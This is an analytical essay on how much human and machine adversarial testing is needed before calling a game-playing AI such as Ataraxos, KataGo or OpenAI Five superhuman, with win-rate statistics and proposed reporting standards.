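Sokota and colleagues tested their own program, Ataraxos, in 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (2025), described the program's level as "vastly superhuman".

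The conditions gave Niemeijer a fair chance to adapt. He knew that Ataraxos would not change in response to his play, and the schedule left him time to prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part and a further $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, so, unlike the poker professionals, he could earn more only by doing better against the program. But the paper describes no practice games before the series, so he had to find and use any exploit within the 20 games that counted.

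An evenly matched program would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts if the games were independent, which is doubtful when one player is learning. The score is consistent with a long-run win rate as low as about 74% of decisive games, which would still make Ataraxos clearly stronger than Niemeijer over a series like this.

His preparation may have helped him less than it would have against the Go programs. Ataraxos was frozen, but it chose its starting arrangement and its moves partly at random. A plan that worked once might meet a different arrangement the next time, so Niemeijer needed to find a general pattern in its play rather than a sequence he could repeat.

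In August 2025, people at the Stratego World Championship played 40 demonstration games against Ataraxos and won two. These games tested the program against a wider range of opponents and styles, but they probably provide little evidence about whether players learn to play better against it, because the 40 games were shared among visitors, leaving few for each.

### A hundred more games of Barrage

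The same team built a version of Ataraxos for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Three of the world's top four players each played it over 50 games, and Niemeijer, who was ranked first, played a second series. All three knew it would not adapt. The program used only its neural network in the first three series, and in the last it also searched ahead before each move.

| Opponent | Version | Program's wins | Losses | Draws |
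|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | Network alone | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | Network alone | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, first series | Network alone | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, second series | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer's first series was close. The program won 26 of the 47 decisive games, and an evenly matched program would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time. He did slightly worse in the second series, even though he had already played 50 games against a program with the same starting arrangements and a very similar style. Sokota and colleagues credit the search, but the difference between the two series is small enough to be luck.

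These 100 games are better evidence than the 20 games of full Stratego of how well the program holds up against a player who is learning to beat it, but the program became stronger halfway through. Niemeijer may have learned a good deal that the search then offset. A second series against the network alone would have shown whether he was improving.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a full Stratego program, but someone could train an adversary against Ataraxos, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. Ataraxos's code is public, and its original training run cost less than $8,000. An adversary might find a weakness that Niemeijer could not realistically have found in 20 games, and human players could then try to exploit it themselves.

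### Two months on a public ladder

*Generals.io*, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory, provides a longer record of public play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put their program on its two-player ladder for two months. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings, so other players did not learn to push it out of first place in that time. The program also beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first had 256 games to look for a weakness, many more than Niemeijer had, and still lost about three-quarters of them. The total does not show whether that player lost less often with practice, but weekly scores would.

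## How much adaptation testing a superhuman claim needs

The table compares the main tests. A dash means the detail is unclear, and poker results are in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

| Test | Games | Time | Program during the test | Players knew? | Notes shared? | Machine help? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 one-on-one bot, open room, 2017 | Over 1,000 | A day or more | — | Yes | Yes | None known | Visitors found three ways to win |
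| OpenAI Five Arena, 2019 | 7,257 | 4 days | Frozen | Yes | Yes | None known | One team won ten games |
| *Honor of Kings*, 2020 | 642,047 | 5 days | — | Yes | — | None known | Humans won 2.3% |
| AlphaStar against two professionals, 2018–2019 | 11 | 6 weeks | New agent each game | Yes | — | None known | Lost the last game to a repeated trick |
| AlphaStar on the ladder, final version, 2019 | 90 | — | Frozen | No | Replays, afterwards | None known | Won 61; no confirmed exploit |
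| KataGo in ordinary public use, to 2022 | Very many | About 3 years | Frozen releases | Yes | Yes | None aimed at exploits | No repeatable exploit known |
| KataGo bot against Kellin Pelrine | 15 | — | Frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes, before play | Lost 14 |
| Quake III, one map, 2018 | Up to 72 | 6 hours | Frozen | Yes | Yes | None known | Testers won consistently |
| Quake III, changing maps, 2018 | 16 or more | Up to 12 hours | Frozen | Yes | Yes | None known | Testers won 25% |
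| Claudico, poker, 2015 | 80,000 hands | 2 weeks | Changed by hand | Yes | — | — | Lost by 92 mbb |
| Sharp, Arimaa, 2015 | 9 | About a month | No manual changes | Yes | — | — | Won 7 |
| Libratus, poker, 2017 | 120,000 hands | 20 days | Changed nightly | Yes | Mixed incentives | — | Won by 147 mbb |
| Cepheus, poker, 2015 | 3.6 million hands | 2 years | Frozen | Yes | Strategy public | Exact calculation | At most 1 mbb to gain |
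| Ataraxos, Stratego, 2025 | 20 | 3 weeks | Frozen | Yes | One player | None known | Won 15, lost 1, drew 4 |
| *Generals.io* program, 2026 | 1,147 | 2 months | — | — | — | — | Won 82.5% |

### What the exploited programs had in common

Whether people learned to exploit a program's weaknesses depended less on the number of games than on whether the same people could keep playing the same program and were trying to break it. Two testers needed at most 72 games to beat the Quake III agents consistently on one map, while the public used KataGo for about three years without developing a repeatable way to exploit its weakness. The Quake testers, Pelrine and the visitors who played the Dota 2 bot for prizes met both conditions, but AlphaStar's ladder opponents and most KataGo users did not.

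Libratus, Cepheus and Ataraxos held up against people who knew what they were facing. All three randomize their play, which makes it hard to repeat a winning line. This does not guarantee safety, since the no-limit poker bots of 2016 also came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium and were still badly exploitable.

The machine-help column is less reassuring. KataGo is the only program in the table known to have faced an opponent trained to beat its finished version, and it lost. Cepheus is the only one whose worst case anyone has calculated. Sharp, Libratus, Ataraxos and the *Generals.io* program held up against people in the time those people had, but a machine might easily beat some of these programs.

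### What a winning streak proves

Suppose a program has a chance p of winning each game. It will win n games in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound, which is roughly the lowest win rate that still fits an unbroken run of wins:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Wins without a loss | Lower bound on the win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
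| 29 | 90% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A program that would lose more than three-quarters of its games against OG could still have beaten them 2–0. Five straight wins are the fewest that put the lower bound on a program's win rate above 50%, so 5–0 is about the least that supports calling it better than a particular opponent. A longer match with some losses can also support that claim, since 15 wins in 20 games give a lower bound of about 54%. Master, a version of AlphaGo, won 60 games against professionals without a loss. In 2019, Irpan cited that record as an example of a program that really was too good for people.

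The bounds apply only to opponents who resemble those the program played and know only what those opponents knew at the time. A KataGo bot could beat 299 professionals in a row and then lose to an amateur who has learned the cyclic attack.

The bounds also assume that the organisers fixed the number of games beforehand. An evenly matched program has a 25% chance of winning a two-game match 2–0. But if its developers can stop the match as soon as it leads by two games, with a limit of ten games, they can announce a win 55% of the time.

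### How many games it takes to find a flaw

In OpenAI's four-day Arena, the first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat. Suppose that every game played by people probing a program has a 1-in-459 chance of revealing a flaw, whatever happened in the other games. The number of games needed for a 95% chance of finding it is then

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/459) ≈ 1,374

This estimate is less precise than it looks, because a single first success is very weak evidence about a rate. A first win at that point is reasonably consistent with any true chance from about 1 in 125 to 1 in 18,000, which would require anywhere from 370 to 54,000 games. A win also doesn't necessarily mean that the player found an exploit. If only the team with ten wins found one in the Arena's 7,257 games, the same formula gives about 21,700 games, three times as many as people played.

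The calculation also works in reverse. If n games pass without a discovery, the chance per game could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That upper limit is about 14% after 20 games and 0.3% after 1,000.

People learn as they play, so ten games by one person are not equivalent to one game by each of ten people, although everything above treats them that way. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 people who had not recently played the simple games they were given. Each person completed at least 11 games. In a small version of Othello, beginners tend to flip as many discs as they can, which is often a mistake. By the end, 10 of the 11 Othello players had improved at choosing the best move in positions where the choice mattered most. All 12 players of a four-in-a-row game came to agree more often with a strong computer solver. The typical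 player was improving within the first ten games.

Most Arena teams left before they could learn much. GamesBeat reports that people played for an average of two and a half hours, while one person played for nearly 30 hours.

The number of games each tester plays could matter more than the total number played. Suppose a tester has no chance of finding a flaw in the AI in the first ten games and a 2% chance in every game after that. A hundred testers who play ten games each will find nothing in 1,000 games, while one tester who plays 159 games has a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

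Rare ideas have the opposite effect. Suppose one tester in a hundred thinks of the right strategy and soon finds the flaw, while the other 99 never find it. The average chance of finding it per game could still be 1 in 459. But if 30 testers play 46 games each, for a total of 1,380, there is only a 26% chance that the group includes anyone with the right idea, whereas the simple formula gives a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

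When players share notes, one player's half-finished idea can become another's exploit, which speeds up the search. But players who read the same forum may all try the same things, so their thousand games could test fewer strategies than a hundred games by people working separately. Wins also come in clusters once someone finds a trick. WIN.gg noted that Arena teams repeated their most successful patterns because the program stayed the same.

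No fixed number of games is therefore enough. A good test needs people who play for a long time, and enough of them to bring different ideas. Having them work separately at first and compare notes later would probably help. Even such a test might miss a flaw as hard to find by chance as KataGo's.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

Some researchers call a program superhuman if its average strength is high enough. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) still call Go programs superhuman while describing a strategy that consistently beats them.

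The best argument for this usage is that average strength is real and useful to know. Lantz describes a match in which Shin Jinseo, the top human Go player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two. In an interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse called it the first match between the top human and a program already known to be superhuman. Three games are too few to measure the gap, but anyone choosing a program to study with would want to know that the best player alive accepts a head start against it. The cyclic attack doesn't make the program worse for teaching ordinary Go.

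A program's average result depends on who is playing it. Pelrine, an amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won. As more people learn the attack he used, a frozen program will win less often against the same community. A claim about average strength is fine if it includes who the opponents were and when they played.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses a stricter standard, under which a program isn't better than humans at a game if a strong human can reliably beat it under normal rules. Korzekwa gives a good reason for this standard in his analysis of AlphaStar. The best humans don't have many flaws that any skilled opponent could find within a few games, and professionals don't win tournaments by getting an opponent to repeat the same obvious mistake. Some of the 20 people in his informal survey also thought AlphaStar's wins over professionals weren't enough to rate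 it as at least equal to the best humans.

One objection is that this standard has no end point, since a critic can always ask for another month of testing. Taken to the extreme, it requires perfect play. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected to a related confusion in the post's original title, which used the word "un-solved". Solving a game has a precise meaning in game theory, and a program can beat every human at chess without chess being solved. Of the programs in the table, only Cepheus comes close to solving its game. The objection is fair, but developers can answer it by stating how much testing the program survived instead of claiming that it has no flaws.

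Another complaint is that the test is unfair because people can study a frozen program that can't learn from them. If a chess champion forgot every game overnight while the challengers kept their notes, the challengers would probably find a trap that worked every day, but few people would conclude that the challengers had become better at chess. Irpan saw something similar in the OG player N0tail's belief that his team would win reliably over fifty games. Irpan thought that people take pride in learning from a few examples and would start to run out of excuses if a program could do it too.

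But developers choose to freeze their programs, and Libratus shows that they don't have to. If people will use a frozen program, the claim should cover it. Human champions are also hard to beat partly because they avoid falling for the same trick twice, so it seems odd to exclude that ability from the comparison.

Letting a program learn may not fix the problem. Guo and colleagues tested four designs for language-model agents that keep lessons from earlier games. Over 128 games per environment, the agents' improvements came and went, unlike those of the human players. The agents often wrote down sensible principles and then failed to follow them. The study did not test agents trained directly on the games by trial and error, which might do much better.

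A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* suggested a more demanding test: a language model would have to learn Go to a superhuman level and also recover quickly from attacks. A developer who thinks it is unfair to test a frozen program could try a similar test, and report how many times the program loses to a trick before the trick stops working.

### Using machines to look for exploits

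Human testing is slow and expensive. Electronic Arts tried to automate some of it while developing its ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Testers had been looking for unfair ways to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper, and had to repeat the search whenever developers changed its behaviour.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained an attacker to score against the goalkeeper one-on-one. The attacker used the same buttons and sticks as a human player. To keep it from relying on tricks too fast for people, the team let it act only every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements.

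In 20 runs of ordinary training, the attacker always settled on one of two shots, nine times on one and eleven times on the other. A developer would have had to fix the weakness to both shots before learning about any other weaknesses.

The team's solution was to stop rewarding shots that earlier attackers had already found:

1. Train an attacker until it scores on 90% of attempts or stops improving.
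2. Record its usual type of shot and the average position it shoots from.
3. Train a new attacker, which gets no reward for goals with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position.
4. Repeat, adding each successful strategy to the list.

Ten rounds took 14 hours on one high-end desktop computer, and 30 rounds took 48 hours. In the 30-round run, 19 attackers passed the minimum scoring rate of 10%, but only three of the last eleven did. When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The researchers had used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked.

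This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't say how many of the testers' exploits the search missed. People also still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey. One attacker learned to score without taking a shot, which the software didn't record because the researchers hadn't expected it.

Developers also need human testers to check repairs. Two runs with different random starting points found somewhat different strategies, so an exploit's absence from a new run doesn't prove that developers have fixed it. Testing with the old attacker doesn't prove it either, because a small change in the goalkeeper can make that attacker fail even if the weakness remains. Fuchs and colleagues recommend that a person try the old exploit by hand.

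Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a test of agents against both machine and human exploiters in *Street Fighter II*, a one-on-one fighting game. Ding froze the best agent from each of six training methods and trained a new opponent to beat it. These opponents won between 88% and 100% of their games, depending on the method and which side the agent played.

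Ratings barely predicted which agents would resist the trained opponents. Among agents playing on the left side, the best one from league training, the method used for AlphaStar, was rated 600 points above the best one from a simpler method. On the usual Elo scale, the league agent should therefore win about 97% of games between them. But the trained opponents beat the league agent 94% of the time and the other agent 96%.

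People beat the agents too, and with much simpler methods. The agents defended sensibly against attacks, but a player who stayed in a defensive posture and used low kicks at the right moments could win fairly consistently. Ding doesn't report how many people tried or how many games they played. The agents were also far from superhuman, since the game's built-in opponent could beat most of them. The experiment is a useful demonstration of the two kinds of testing, but it doesn't show how a much stronger fighting-game program would do.

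A machine can find an attack that few people would have the patience to discover, as in Go, but someone still has to check whether a person can use it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noted that human exploiters, once they reach a winning position, close off the Go program's chances to recover, while the trained adversary often leaves them open. But most people use the exploit less reliably because they haven't practised it enough. A machine's win rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would win with the same attack.

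A sensible order would be to let people probe the program first, then run a machine search for attacks, and then give the best games from that search to new human testers. The first stage measures what people can find unaided, which can't be measured once they have seen the machine's attack.

### Matching the claim to the test

Developers could avoid much of the argument by choosing a claim that fits the evidence they have. The table gives one possible scale.

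| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The program beat these players | Any match, with all its games reported |
| It is superhuman in ordinary play | Enough games against top players for the 95% lower bound on its win rate to exceed 50% |
| It held up against this much probing | Repeated play by people who know it is a program, can study its games and have a reason to beat it |
| It is superhuman against people trying to exploit it | Weeks of such play, with top players among the testers, followed by a machine search whose results people can use; no challenger wins half of a new series |
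| Nobody can gain more than a stated amount | A calculation of exploitability |

Requiring "weeks" of play is a judgement. A few hours were enough for the Quake testers and a day for the visitors in Seattle, but OpenAI Five's four days ended before anyone could see whether the exploit against it would spread. Even with weeks of play, people would not have found the KataGo attack without a machine, so the fourth claim requires both weeks of human play and a machine search.

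Whatever the claim, the developer should publish:

- which version people played, and any changes during the test;
- whether testers could replay it at will, save games, or run a copy on their own computers;
- how many hours each tester spent, as well as the total;
- what testers earned for winning and for explaining how they won;
- when the test was due to end, and whether the organisers decided this in advance;
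- the dated record of every challenger, including results from private matches.

Private matches matter because their results can differ from those of public matches. OpenAI pointed out in April 2019 that, before OpenAI Five beat OG, both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private but lost their live matches against professionals.

Challengers' individual records are at least as important as the average, but even basic facts about repeat winners in the Arena are hard to establish. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. With 29 winning teams, that implies at least 44 human wins, two more than OpenAI counted. GamesBeat can be read as reporting that four teams won at least two in a row, three of which won at least three, but that still implies at least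 43. A published list of results would have resolved the discrepancy.

The best record among thousands of challengers will partly reflect luck. To correct for this, the organisers could invite the most successful few back to play 20 new games each against the same version. A challenger who wins 15 of them very likely has a better than even chance of beating the program in any given game. Fewer wins could still reveal an exploit if the challenger is an amateur who would normally lose almost every game.

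Existing advice on comparing programs with people mostly deals with other problems. Korzekwa focuses on whether AlphaStar had an unfair advantage in speed and vision. Guo and colleagues warn that human results vary with people's attention, motivation, prior knowledge and way of learning, and that collecting them over many games is expensive. They also criticise treating human scores as a fixed ceiling, and argue for tracking how people's decisions change with practice. The scale above requires the same care over who the players are and what controls the program uses, but it also considers what happens when players try to break the program.

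### Two recent claims

Straka and colleagues call their *Generals.io* program superhuman, and they have good evidence for this in ordinary play. Based on 256 games, the lower bound on its win rate against its strongest human opponent is about 69%. But without dated scores or an adversary trained against the program, the results don't establish that it is superhuman against people trying to exploit it.

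Elon Musk proposed a much more prominent test in November 2025, when he wrote that he wanted to see whether Grok 5, the next AI model from his company xAI, could beat the best human team at *League of Legends* in 2026. The game is in the same genre as Dota 2. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the 2025 world champions, accepted the challenge, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, offered to discuss it. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that xAI expected to launch the model in the first quarter of 2026.

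The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. Particle.news' *Musk Proposes 2026 Grok 5 Match Against League of Legends Champions* reported that T1 and Riot were interested but that nobody had formally arranged an exhibition.

Musk did set some sensible conditions. According to GameRevolution, the program would have to watch the monitor through a camera, see no more than a person with normal eyesight, and react and click no faster than a human. These rules would rule out reading the game state directly, which OpenAI Five did.

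The limit on clicking would need to be more specific, though. In the professional StarCraft II games Korzekwa studied, players often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 while fighting. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. A program that made 600 precise actions a minute in battle could obey a "human" limit and still do things no human can.

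Musk's conditions also don't cover adaptation. They don't specify how many games the teams would play, whether T1 could practise against the same version beforehand, or whether xAI could change the program between games. The last point is especially important because, according to Particle.news, Musk has said Grok 5 can learn a game by reading the instructions and experimenting. If Grok 5 kept learning during the match, the claim should cover the learning system, and the organisers would need to record what it had learned from each game.

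A 3–0 win for Grok would be an impressive result for a general-purpose model. But the lower bound on its win rate would be only 37%, so the result would not by itself show that Grok was better than T1 even in ordinary play. Grok would need to win at least two more games in a row to show that. To test the stronger claim that Grok is superhuman, xAI could give T1 a frozen copy and a few weeks to practise, pay the players for every win, and open the same version to the public afterwards.
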